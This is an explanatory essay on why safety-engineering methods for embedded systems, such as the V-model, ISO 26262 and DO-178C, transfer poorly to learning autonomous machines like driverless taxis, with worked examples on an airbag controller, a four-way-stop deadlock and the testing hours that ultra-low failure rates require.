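# Why embedded systems engineering does not transfer to learning autonomous machines

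## How embedded systems are built, and what a learning autonomous machine is

An embedded system is a computer built into a device to do one defined job, such as firing a car's airbag, working its brakes or moving an aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers have a settled way of building these systems, and safety standards now prescribe much of it. A learning autonomous machine, which may be physical or purely software, pursues goals without step-by-step human control and learns at least part of its behaviour from training data. A familiar example is the driverless taxi.

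People who know both fields disagree about how far the old methods suit the new machines. Joseph Sifakis's *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) starts from the premise that current standards for critical systems do not apply to autonomous systems built from networked devices (the internet of things, or IoT). The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first released in August 2024, instead commits the agency to using its conventional standards "to the greatest extent possible".

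### An airbag controller, from hazard to frozen product

The usual recipe for a dependable embedded system is the V-model. Engineers work down one arm of the V, refining requirements for the whole product into requirements for its parts. They write the code at the bottom, then climb the other arm, testing the parts first and the complete product last. Every step of development has a matching step of testing, as the car-parts supplier Aptiv explains in Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*

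An airbag controller is a good example of the process because Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues analyzed a real one with its manufacturer, TRW Automotive, in *Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA*. TRW kept its failure rates confidential, so the published figures either come from public specifications or are estimates that TRW confirmed as plausible.

Engineers begin with hazards. An airbag can fail to fire in a crash, or it can fire when there is no crash. TRW regards the second as worse, since an airbag that goes off in ordinary driving can make the driver lose control. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers score each hazardous event on three scales and add the scores, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes. Exposure (how often the situation arises) scores up to 4, severity up to 3,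 and controllability up to 3, where 3 means that a driver could hardly control the event or could not control it at all. A total of 10 puts the event at automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A, and lower totals give no level. Unintended firing is at level D, so it has the maximum score on all three scales. The safety goal for that hazard takes on the same level, as does each requirement that engineers derive from the goal, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). The level determines how much testing and documentation the engineers must do.

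Next come the requirements. Together they form a specification: a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check an implementation against. Aljazzar and colleagues wrote theirs with numbers in them. Once the controller has registered a critical crash, the probability that the airbag has still not fired after 20 milliseconds may be at most 1 in 1,000. The probability that it fires later than 45 milliseconds may be at most 1 in 10,000. For unintended firing they took a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rate that they associated with level D in the draft of ISO 26262 then available, and converted it into a probability for a drive of *t* hours:

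P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*), with λ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

The allowed chance over a ten-hour drive is therefore about 1 in 10 million. Other requirements state what the device should do without giving a probability. The supplier HELLA's *Car airbag system* sorts accidents into four severities. At severity 0 no airbag fires, at 1 the first stage may fire, at 2 the first stage fires, and at 3 the second stage fires as well.

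Engineers then divide the job among components. In TRW's design, two acceleration sensors point in opposite directions, so a real impact produces two readings of opposite sign. One microcontroller reads both sensors and a second reads only one. Each microcontroller averages the acceleration over short intervals and counts how often the result crosses a threshold, because driving over a kerb also produces a jolt, but a much shorter one. The airbag fires only if both microcontrollers detect a critical crash. Even then, a transistor must close to supply power to the igniter, and a separate firing chip must receive an "arm" command followed by a "fire" command. Each part has its own requirements, which trace back to the three requirements for the whole system.

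Before building the controller, a team can ask how each component might fail and how that would affect the car. This is failure mode and effects analysis, the FMEA in the paper's title. Aljazzar and colleagues did it by injecting ten kinds of failure into a computer model of the controller, including mismatched sensor amplitudes and a faulty power supply. The versions of the model had between 1,536 and 615,600 distinct states, few enough for software to analyse. The researchers kept the number down by replacing the 1,024 possible values of a sensor reading with a few categories such as "normal driving" and "frontal crash".

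With a single microcontroller, the design slightly exceeded the limit for unintended firing on drives of five and ten hours when the microcontroller or the power supply failed. With two, it met the limit in every case tested. The firing chip was the least reliable component, but when the team let several parts fail, the microcontroller accounted for most of the risk. Adding a second microcontroller would therefore reduce the risk more than using a better firing chip, and TRW uses two microcontrollers in practice.

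At the bottom of the V, programmers write the code. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes this stage under ISO 26262. The unit design specifies the inputs, outputs and error handling of each small piece of software, and unit tests check that piece against its requirements. The tests must also achieve enough structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that they execute. On the way back up, engineers join the pieces and test again. They might feed the assembled controller the signal of a kerb strike and confirm that nothing fires, then install it in a car and run a crash test. Engineers link each test to the requirement it checks, and the records show any requirement without a test or code without a requirement.

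Someone outside the development team then examines the evidence. In the car industry, auditors assess the work, and the ASIL determines how independent they must be. In aviation, a government authority grants approval. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells applicants who follow the aircraft software standard DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level of criticality and to submit specified plans and records.

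After approval the design is frozen, which means that nobody changes the product without redoing part of the V. Sifakis reports that aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, so that the hardware will not change either. Approved aircraft software can still be modified under a procedure in the FAA's 2017 circular. The developer carries out a change impact analysis to establish how far the change extends, what it affects and which verification it requires, and then does that verification. Sifakis's claim that standards for critical systems allow no modification once a product is on the market is therefore too strong for aircraft software.

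Three standards stand behind most of this practice:

- DO-178C governs how developers plan, write, verify and document software for aircraft.
- ISO 26262 governs the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of their electrical and electronic systems.
- IEC 61508 governs electrical, electronic and programmable safety-related systems in general, including those in industrial equipment, and is the "meta-standard" from which ISO 26262 derives, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes.

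### What a cyber-physical system adds

A cyber-physical system couples computers and physical processes through sensors and actuators, often over a network. Examples include electricity grids with automatic control and convoys of lorries that drive close together and brake as a group. The boundary with embedded systems is not sharp, since an airbag controller also senses the physical world and acts on it. But an airbag fires only once, while in a convoy each braking command changes the distances between the lorries, which changes the next sensor readings and therefore the next command. Messages between the lorries also take time to arrive.

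Engineers therefore have to model the machinery and the software as a single system, but the two kinds of model are hard to combine. Physical quantities such as speed change continuously and simultaneously, whereas a program runs one step at a time and responds to events. Engineers have to divide the continuous motion into steps without losing anything that matters, and Sifakis wrote in 2018 that they still lacked a theory for doing this safely and efficiently.

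### Training, and what can change afterwards

A programmer wrote the threshold rule in the airbag controller, whereas a neural network's rule for picking out a pedestrian in a camera image comes from training. Developers start with a general mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and use an algorithm to fit those numbers to data. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes three forms of training. In supervised learning, each example has a label, such as the correct numeral for an image of a handwritten digit. The algorithm typically compares the function's output with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in examples without labels, for instance by sorting them into groups. In reinforcement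 learning, the system acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and the algorithm adjusts it towards actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Each form of training produces a learned component, a part whose input-output behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's instructions.

For safety, a great deal depends on whether the parameters can change later, and on who checks the change.

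A *frozen model* keeps the same parameters while in use. Many cars on sale in 2025 had emergency braking that relies on a camera and a frozen pedestrian detector. In aviation, the FAA cites ACAS X, the newer generation of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, in which risk models developed through machine learning replaced an algorithm that designers had built around scenarios. A frozen model can be fully deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always give the same behaviour. It may still be unpredictable, meaning that engineers cannot say in advance what it will do in situations they have not tested.

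With *periodic updates*, the developer replaces a frozen model with a retrained one and tests the new version before release. Tesla's cars are the best-known case. Sifakis wrote about monthly software updates in 2018, and in 2025 Tesla was still sending new versions of its driver-assistance software to cars over the air. The FAA accepts the approach in principle for aircraft, provided every new version goes through safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often updates can be released. When a company advertises that its vehicles "learn from every mile", it usually means that the vehicles record data and the learning happens later in a data centre.

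*Learning in service* means that the parameters change while the machine is operating, with no release step in between. It is still rare in safety-critical use. The FAA calls such systems "learning AI", as opposed to "learned AI", which covers both frozen models and periodic updates. It draws the line there because nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing. Any assurance would have to address the learning process itself, which the 2024 roadmap treats as a topic for research. Everyday examples have low stakes. Google's Nest Learning Thermostat adjusts its heating schedule to a household's habits. Car engines have long used a very narrow form of learning in service, in which the controller learns a small correction to the fuel supply from an exhaust sensor, within limits set by a programmer.

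### Automation, autonomy and the limits of use

A lift controller and a driverless taxi both run without an operator, but only the taxi is autonomous in the sense used here. Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention by adapting to variations in the environment. It includes choosing among possible goals, planning the operations that achieve them, and adapting, for example by learning. He treats the degree of autonomy as the product of the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the mission, and the absence of human intervention. He attaches no units to these factors, so the product is an aid to thinking and not a measurement, but it explains why the lift does not qualify. A lift needs no human intervention, but its degree of autonomy is close to zero because its environment and mission are so simple. The environment is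 a shaft with a known number of floors, and the mission may be no more than a fixed rule: keep going in one direction while calls remain, then reverse.

The taxi is high on all three. Sifakis reprints a list of 28 abilities that the California PATH project, a transport research programme, proposed for self-driving cars. The list includes merging at high speed, finding a parking space, giving way to emergency vehicles and responding to bystanders directing traffic after a crash. A driverless taxi need not learn in service to do any of this, since its models can be frozen. Autonomy and learning are separate properties. The pedestrian detector in an ordinary car is learned but pursues no goals, and engineers can program a spacecraft to plan its own manoeuvres without any training.

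The car industry grades automation with a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car handles steering and speed under certain conditions while a human supervises. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, but the human must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human within stated limits, and Level 5 has no such limits. Sifakis's table lists the robotic taxi as an example of Level 5, but Waymo's taxis in American cities in 2025 fit Level 4 better because they served only defined areas. Aviation is starting with lower levels of automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works together with them, and a second proposal is planned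 for 2026.

The stated limits of a Level 4 vehicle are called its operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and users, in which a machine is meant to work. A self-driving taxi's domain might be the streets inside a mapped boundary, up to a certain speed and without snow. A lift's domain includes its shaft and maximum load, though few people would use the term for a lift. Similarly, the FAA says developers of learned components for aircraft must consider the range of operating conditions that the product will meet over its whole life.

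A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the airbag controller, the top claim might be that unintended firing stays below 10⁻⁸ per hour. It would rest on narrower claims that the engineers found the relevant hazards, that the requirements cover them, that no single failure breaks the limit, and that the finished controller meets its requirements. Each claim points to a document, such as the failure analysis or a test record, and a reviewer can attack the argument by finding a missing hazard or weak evidence. Engineers can also build a safety case for a learned component. Ellis and colleagues suggest measuring its uncertainty, its robustness when the surroundings change, and its ability to fail gracefully. The top claim for a taxi would also have to name the operational design domain, because a taxi that is acceptably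 safe on dry city streets may not be in snow.

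## The assumptions compared one by one

Most of the conceptual argument that embedded systems engineering does not transfer comes from a handful of computer scientists. In *The Embedded Systems Design Challenge* (2006), Henzinger and Sifakis distinguished critical engineering from best-effort engineering. Critical engineering, practised by aircraft makers, tries to guarantee safety even under extreme conditions. Best-effort engineering, common in telecommunications, tries to get the most out of a system under expected conditions and accepts an occasional loss of service. Henzinger and Sifakis did not discuss learning, but they expected the gap between the two practices to widen because engineers knew less and less about where their devices would be used and because newer processors were harder to analyse.

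Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for methods of checking designs automatically, extended the argument to autonomous systems in 2018. Harel, Marron and Sifakis developed it further in *Autonomics* (2019), as did Sifakis and Harel in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022). Harald Rueß of fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, summarized a very similar argument in a table in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022).

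These five works are not fully independent. Sifakis wrote or co-wrote four of them, and Rueß describes traditional systems as "centralized, deterministic, nonevolvable", much as Sifakis did in 2018. The works argue mainly from concepts and examples, so the strength of their argument depends on its logic.

### Six contrasts

Rueß uses the term "embodied systems" for federations of increasingly autonomous machines that keep learning. A federation is a changing group of separately controlled machines that act together. The first three columns below are his. The last two, added here, give the method that relies on each old assumption and the step at which that method fails.

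| | Embedded systems | Embodied systems | Method that relies on the old assumption | Step at which it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Centralized | Federated | Testing the parts, then the whole they form | Integration: the group changes after the test |
| Behaviour | Deterministic | Largely unpredictable | Letting a few tests stand for many untested cases | Drawing conclusions from the test results |
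| Context | Well defined | Uncertain | Hazard lists and worst-case analysis | Hazard analysis, before design begins |
| Maintenance | Updates | Self-learning | Change impact analysis and repeat verification | Release: behaviour changes without one |
| Requirement | Dependability | Trustworthiness | Numerical limits on failure | Writing the requirement for the whole system |
| Human control | Yes | Increasingly no | Leaving unforeseen situations to an operator | Risk assessment: there is no operator |

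Context matters most, because hazard analysis comes first and everything later in the V-model builds on it. Critical engineers, as Henzinger and Sifakis describe them, work out the worst case and permanently reserve enough computing power and spare equipment to meet it. That is affordable when the worst case is close to the normal one. In a city street it is not. A car travelling at speed *v* that reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at a rate *a* covers this distance before it stops:

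d = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If its designers assume that a child could run out from behind any parked van 5 metres ahead, the car may pass parked vans at no more than about 20 km/h. If the child could appear 2 metres ahead, the limit falls to about 10 km/h. Human drivers go faster because they judge which vans look risky, planning for the likely case and accepting some danger.

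Listing the hazards is also harder. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles in nine categories. Engineers usually design a way to detect each listed hazard, contain its effects and recover from it. The analysts of TRW's airbag controller injected ten kinds of failure, which can combine into 45 pairs. The 176 types of hazard can combine into 15,400 pairs and 893,200 sets of three. Aircraft engineers do not examine every combination either, but they can often argue that two failures have separate causes and will rarely coincide. Road hazards tend to occur together, since rain, for example, can cause glare, longer braking distances and pedestrians looking down under umbrellas.

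The loss of human control is an obstacle mainly when the surroundings are also uncertain. In conventional practice, according to Sifakis, designers sort dangerous situations into those that the system can handle and those that they leave to a human operator, such as the pilot who takes over from an autopilot. Without an operator, no one is left to handle the second group. SAE Level 3 keeps a driver on call, which Sifakis and Harel consider very risky because the driver needs time and information to understand what is going on. But lifts have no operator, and Rueß himself counts driverless metros among current industrial practice. Metro designers know nearly everything that can happen on the track, and stopping the train is usually safe.

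The contrast in the requirement row depends on what "trustworthiness" means. Sifakis and Harel explain dependability in terms of probabilities such as reliability and availability, so engineers can write limits like the airbag's 10⁻⁸ per hour. Rueß follows a European Commission expert group in asking that a trustworthy machine also be lawful and ethical, but nobody has a failure rate for ethical behavior. Even lawfulness is hard to require strictly, since he points out that traffic would flow less smoothly if no driver ever crossed a solid line. Sifakis and Harel instead call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse and attacks. By that definition the airbag controller already had to be trustworthy, so this requirement does not distinguish it from a learning autonomous machine.

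### The five functions of an autonomous agent

Sifakis and Harel break an autonomous agent, such as the software driving a taxi, into five functions.

*Perception* identifies objects, such as a cyclist, a red light or a parked van, from camera images and other signals. Developers usually use neural networks for it. *Reflection* uses those objects to build a running model of the surroundings, with their positions, their speeds and what they might do next. *Goal management* selects goals that are compatible in the current situation, such as avoiding a collision, getting through the junction and reaching the destination. *Planning* works out the braking and steering commands that achieve those goals. *Knowledge management* maintains the store of concepts and methods that the other functions use, and adds to it when the agent meets something new. Harel and colleagues had earlier called this function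 self-adaptation.

The agent keeps repeating the cycle, perhaps ten times a second for driving. According to Sifakis and Harel, a thermostat or a lift needs none of the five functions.

The old methods fit some of these functions much better than others. Engineers can usually specify moment-to-moment goals exactly, such as keeping a safe distance or following a set path, and Sifakis and Harel say that engineers can meet them with well-established control theory. Long-term goals such as finishing the trip leave more room for error. Manoeuvres like overtaking or crossing a junction are the hardest, because the agent has to stay safe while relying on guesses about what other people will do. Although Sifakis and Harel are two of the strongest critics of the old practice, they would therefore keep it for part of the machine, in a design that combines programmed and learned parts.

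Sifakis and Harel's definition does not fit driverless taxis well as companies build them. A taxi with frozen models cannot form new concepts or goals on the road. Its developer does that work between releases, so the taxi performs four of the functions itself and relies on the developer for the fifth. Sifakis and Harel allow for this by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from fixed knowledge to self-generated knowledge. Their claims about machines that generate their own knowledge therefore apply to few safety-critical machines in use.

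### The case against the V-model

Engineers who follow the V-model assume from the start that they know the requirements and can divide them among the components. Sifakis challenged both assumptions in 2018, and Sifakis and Harel challenged them again for autonomous systems.

Harel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of knowing the requirements with an employer who wants a robot to replace a cleaner. The specification could list actions (where and how to sweep), things to remove (dust, hair) or results (what the floor should look like afterwards). Whichever the employer chooses, someone still has to decide whether the robot may unplug a lamp that is in its way, and how much risk of breaking things is acceptable. In their other example, a robot that parks cars, customers could fairly ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would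 do then. Engineers can turn each of these questions into a requirement once somebody has asked it, but under the V-model they need the full list before they design anything.

Training makes verification harder. As Sifakis points out, nobody who develops an image classifier writes down how a dog looks different from a cat, so there is no requirement to verify the result against. Rueß says that data replace the functional requirements, and that some relevant data may turn up only during development or after the product is in use.

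One of the 28 abilities on the California PATH list is yielding to pedestrians at crossings. When engineers divide this requirement, the planning function's share is an ordinary embedded requirement. Given the pedestrian's distance and the car's speed, the car must start braking early enough to stop. The reflection function has to estimate whether a person standing at the kerb is about to cross, which depends on what that person intends. The perception function has to report every pedestrian. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers can count the network's mistakes on labelled pictures, but they have no rule to check it against.

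Sifakis and Harel propose relative verification as a partial remedy. Engineers prove the programmed parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct too. This first requires a definition of "correct" for a learned part, which they presume will be probabilistic. In the pedestrian crossing example, the V-model still works for the planner but fails for the detector. Because the proof about the planner assumes a correct detector, its guarantee is only as strong as the probability that engineers can establish for the detector.

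The right arm of the V has a similar problem. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent of code coverage for an autonomous system, because there is no complete list of situations against which to measure coverage. They add that testing after implementation finds design errors late. This is one reason they give for much of the software industry's move to agile methods, in which developers revise the design and requirements as they write the code. They do not claim that agile methods would make a taxi safe. Sifakis thought the main merit of these methods was their criticism of the V-model, and he and Harel describe a rigorous replacement as an open problem.

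Sifakis and Harel weaken this case when they say that the V-model's assumptions are unrealistic even for complex systems with no autonomy, since engineers mostly modify existing systems and reuse components. Aircraft makers do this and also revise requirements during a project, yet they still work to a limit that Sifakis puts at around 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If the method worked for aircraft even though its assumptions were false, false assumptions can't fully explain why it would fail for autonomous taxis.

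Some machines' requirements never stop needing revision. An airbag team can change its requirements for two years and then freeze them, because car crashes will be much the same in ten years. Harel and colleagues stress that new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. Rental electric scooters spread through American cities within about a year from late 2017, and a team that had frozen its list of road users in 2016 would have had to reopen it. The V-model can accommodate such a change, but only if somebody notices the need and the team has time to repeat the process.

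### Four cars that wait forever

Dividing a requirement can fail even when every part is programmed and correct. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four vehicles at a four-way stop that all obey the right-of-way rule and wait for each other.

Under the usual American rule, when cars reach the junction together, each driver gives way to the car on the right. Suppose one car arrives from each direction at the same moment. The car from the north has the car from the west on its right, so it waits. The car from the west waits for the car from the south, the car from the south waits for the car from the east, and the car from the east waits for the car from the north. All four cars stay stopped, and the rule provides no way to break the deadlock.

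Each car meets its own requirement, which is never to enter ahead of a car on its right. The junction as a whole fails to meet a requirement that any engineer would want, which is that some car eventually goes. The fault is easy to miss because it occurs in only one of the 15 combinations of approaches that cars can arrive from, the one where all four approaches are occupied. In the other 14, at least one car has nobody on its right and can set off. A team that tests its car against one or two others will never see the problem.

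Human drivers break the tie with a wave. Engineers could use a rule, such as letting the car from the north go first. A single manufacturer can add this rule through ordinary V-model work, by writing the missing requirement for the whole junction and deriving a new one for each car. If the four cars come from four manufacturers, nobody is in charge of the junction, and a rule helps only if all four companies adopt compatible versions, whether or not the cars use learning.

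Sifakis and Harel rank architectures, the patterns by which parts coordinate, from easiest to hardest to analyse:

- **Static:** a fixed number of parts in fixed positions, such as the controllers in a smart building.
- **Parametric:** fixed kinds of part and a fixed pattern of coordination, but any number of parts. An example is a token ring, a network in which computers take turns to transmit by passing a token round.
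- **Dynamic:** parts join and leave during operation, as the clients of a server do.
- **Mobile:** the parts also move, like phones in a mobile network.
- **Self-organizing:** the rules that a part follows also depend on its place in the group. In a convoy, the leading lorry follows different rules from the rest.

In a static system, engineers test the same arrangement that people will use. For systems further down the list, a successful test covers only one of many possible arrangements. Sifakis and Harel note that automatic verification faces mathematical limits as soon as the number of parts can vary.

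This ranking describes the difference better than Rueß's "centralized" and "federated" do. Embedded systems were spread over many computers long before they could learn. According to a blog post by the chip-design company Cadence, older cars had many processors doing one job each, while newer designs have fewer processors doing more. Cars have therefore been getting more centralized. Engineers had methods for the older, distributed systems too. Henzinger and Sifakis reported in 2006 that people in the field considered time-triggered networks indispensable for cars with electronic steering and braking. In such a network, each controller sends its messages at times the designers fixed in advance.

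Those methods needed a fixed set of members and somebody with authority over all of them. Traffic at a junction has neither, and nor does the retail system that Rueß imagines, in which factories and delivery firms bid to make and deliver a pair of trainers that a customer has designed. The system's designer does not know who will take part.

### Deterministic and still unpredictable

Rueß contrasts "deterministic" with "largely unpredictable", but a frozen model can be both, and so can systems that learn nothing. A chaotic physical system follows fixed laws, yet nobody can forecast it far ahead, as *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) notes. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) recorded how much memory and processor time different programs used on Intel machines, with no learning involved, and tried to forecast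 both. Some simple programs were easy to forecast, but more complex ones, including the widely used compiler gcc, were not. The researchers conjectured that complexity can overwhelm a forecasting model even when the underlying system is deterministic.

In *Determinism* (2021), Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour.

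Whether a frozen pedestrian detector is deterministic depends on how its input is defined. If the input is an array of pixel values, the detector is deterministic, at least when the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time. An engineer can replay a recording and get the same answer, so conventional repeat testing still works. If the input is "a pedestrian in a dark coat, 20 metres away, at dusk", the detector is not deterministic, because millions of different pixel arrays fit that description and it may find the pedestrian in some and miss her in others. Requirements are about pedestrians, so determinism at the level of pixels is less useful to a safety engineer than it first appears.

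Conventional embedded systems can also have sudden jumps in output. Henzinger and Sifakis observe that robustness in a physical system can mean continuity, where a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Programs have no such guarantee, and flipping one bit of input can change the entire output. The airbag controller has such a jump, because a slightly stronger signal can make it fire. But the engineers chose the threshold, so they know where it is and can test on either side of it, and the results also hold for all the values further away.

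A neural network that labels images also has thresholds. Its internal scores usually change smoothly with the pixels, but the label switches abruptly when one score overtakes another. Training determines where these switches occur, and nobody has a list of them. Rueß cites attacks that changed the answers of many trained classifiers by altering a single pixel. Replaying a recording still gives the same result, but the traditional inference from tested cases to untested ones fails.

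The "deterministic" embedded system is partly an idealization. Lee (2015) notes in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* that differential equations, synchronous digital circuits and single-threaded programs are all deterministic models, but that cyber-physical systems combine them in ways that lose the determinism. Timing is one difficulty. Sifakis writes that nobody can estimate precisely how long even a simple instruction will take on a modern processor, because the processor fetches data from several layers of memory and starts work that may turn out to be unnecessary. To make timing predictable, designers of critical systems chose simple processors, sometimes without an operating system, and fixed the schedule in advance.

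They can do the same for groups of machines. *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* (Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues, 2021) traces the nondeterminism of many distributed programs to unconstrained interactions between their parts. It proposes components called reactors, which handle events according to a shared logical time, so that a program can run on several computers and still be deterministic. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) reports that Lee is drafting a book in which he argues that nondeterminism comes from modelling choices and is not an inevitable result of running programs in parallel. A federation can therefore be deterministic if its members accept common rules, which the four cars did not do.

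In *Certainty or Intelligence*, Lee (2024) says that designers of autonomous systems have conflicting goals, because they want proof that only safe behaviour is possible and also want the machine to adapt to circumstances it has not met before. In the abstract of his talk, he claims only that certainty and intelligence "may be fundamentally incompatible". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because a car engine's learned fuel correction changes in service yet is certain to stay within its programmed limits. Certainty and adaptation conflict when nobody can set such limits, or when limits tight enough to be safe would leave the machine unable to do its job.

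### How much of the difference comes from learning

Harel and colleagues claim that many of the challenges they describe would remain even if engineers solved every open problem in machine learning or used no machine learning at all. Most of Rueß's contrasts support this claim, since the changes in architecture, context, requirements and human control do not depend on learning. A driverless taxi whose software was entirely programmed would still meet other companies' cars at four-way stops and drive on streets that its designers could not fully describe. People would still expect it to obey the law and to recognize when a minor breach is sensible, and it would have no driver to take over.

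A frozen model adds the unlisted thresholds described above and ties the machine's competence to its training data. Rueß expected a controller trained on the outskirts of Phoenix to "fail miserably" in the streets of Algiers. Waymo started its taxi service around Phoenix and had extended it to several other American cities by 2025, so a developer can move such a system to new places. Waymo expanded one area at a time, which suggests that it did not take the transfer for granted.

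The old change procedure still applies to periodic updates, but it is harder to carry out. Rueß mentions reports that changing one line of safety-critical aerospace code has sometimes cost more than a million dollars, even though engineers can trace the effects of such a change through the program. Because retraining can alter every parameter in a network at once, a change impact analysis can establish little, though the developer can still test the new version before release.

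Only the maintenance contrast strictly depends on the machine learning in service. Rueß's table says embedded systems can be updated, although his text calls them "nonevolvable". The table is more accurate, as the FAA's procedure for modifying approved software shows. Rueß says current certification requires engineers to specify and verify the behaviour and the operating context before the system enters service, which they cannot do for a machine that keeps changing. He proposes replacing the sequence of designing, building and commissioning with continuous assurance, in which engineers make a provisional safety argument at the start, then monitor and revise it during operation.

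Learning in service also makes faults harder to reproduce. A detector that learns may give different answers to the same image on Monday and Friday. By Lee's reasoning, engineers could still call the detector deterministic if they counted everything the machine took in between those days as part of the input. To investigate a crash on Friday, they would then need a complete record of the week, or at least a copy of the parameters from just before the crash.

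If a regulator permits only frozen models, learning machines no longer differ from embedded systems in how they are maintained, and their faults become easier to reproduce, but most of the other difficulties remain.

Rueß's table has no quantities, so it can't show how serious those difficulties are for a given machine. "Largely unpredictable" would fit a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred or one in ten million. "Increasingly no" human control covers both a taxi that calls remote staff every hour and one that never calls them. The size of a gap can also depend on the operator's choices. Sifakis and Harel accept that confining a vehicle to a limited area makes perception far easier and leaves many fewer situations to deal with. Whether that is enough for a taxi in a mapped district depends on how often it meets situations its designers did not foresee, which somebody has to measure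 by driving the streets and counting them.

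## How much testing a failure rate requires, and what an update does to it

Counting failures works well only when failures are common. A taxi operator can learn within weeks how often its cars scrape a bumper, but fatal failures may be so rare that even a dangerous car gets through its trials without one. Engineers therefore need to know how much they can infer from a clean record.

### Three billion hours

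Suppose a device fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, testers must run the device for so long that one failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−*rt*) = 0.05, which gives *t* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*

The usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours. Testing to that limit (*r* = 10⁻⁹) takes about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years on one unit. If the device fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The airbag controller's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires 300 million hours. A million cars driven for an hour a day would reach that total in 300 days, but their airbags would already have been sold before the test began.

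The aviation limit is reasonable when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that limit, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft is likely to have many systems that critical.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) sets a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 units running at once they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten units. Testing can go faster for devices that seldom have to act. If a device receives one input a day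 and testers can run ten inputs a second, the wait falls to about 1.3 years. That could help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with flight controls, which already handle ten or more inputs a second in normal use.

Another hope was to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, programmers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes less of the risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

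Littlewood and Strigini also worked out that if a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further *t* hours. The program therefore has an even chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving another million is about 0.1%, and claiming a higher chance requires evidence from outside the test.

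### What engineers relied on instead

Makers of flight computers got their extra confidence from simplicity, process, redundancy and proof. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued for systems with so few interacting components that engineers could model their failures accurately and prove properties of the design mathematically. But a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini note that this description may not match reality.

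A good development process is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose a company has used the same process on ten products and all ten have met their reliability target. For an observer who began with no opinion, the probability that the next product also meets it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past successes. With ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses the target.

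Redundancy works well against worn-out hardware because two separate circuits seldom break in the same hour. Engineers tried to get the same benefit for software by having separate teams write versions of a program that vote on each output. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million and runs once a second. The voting system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

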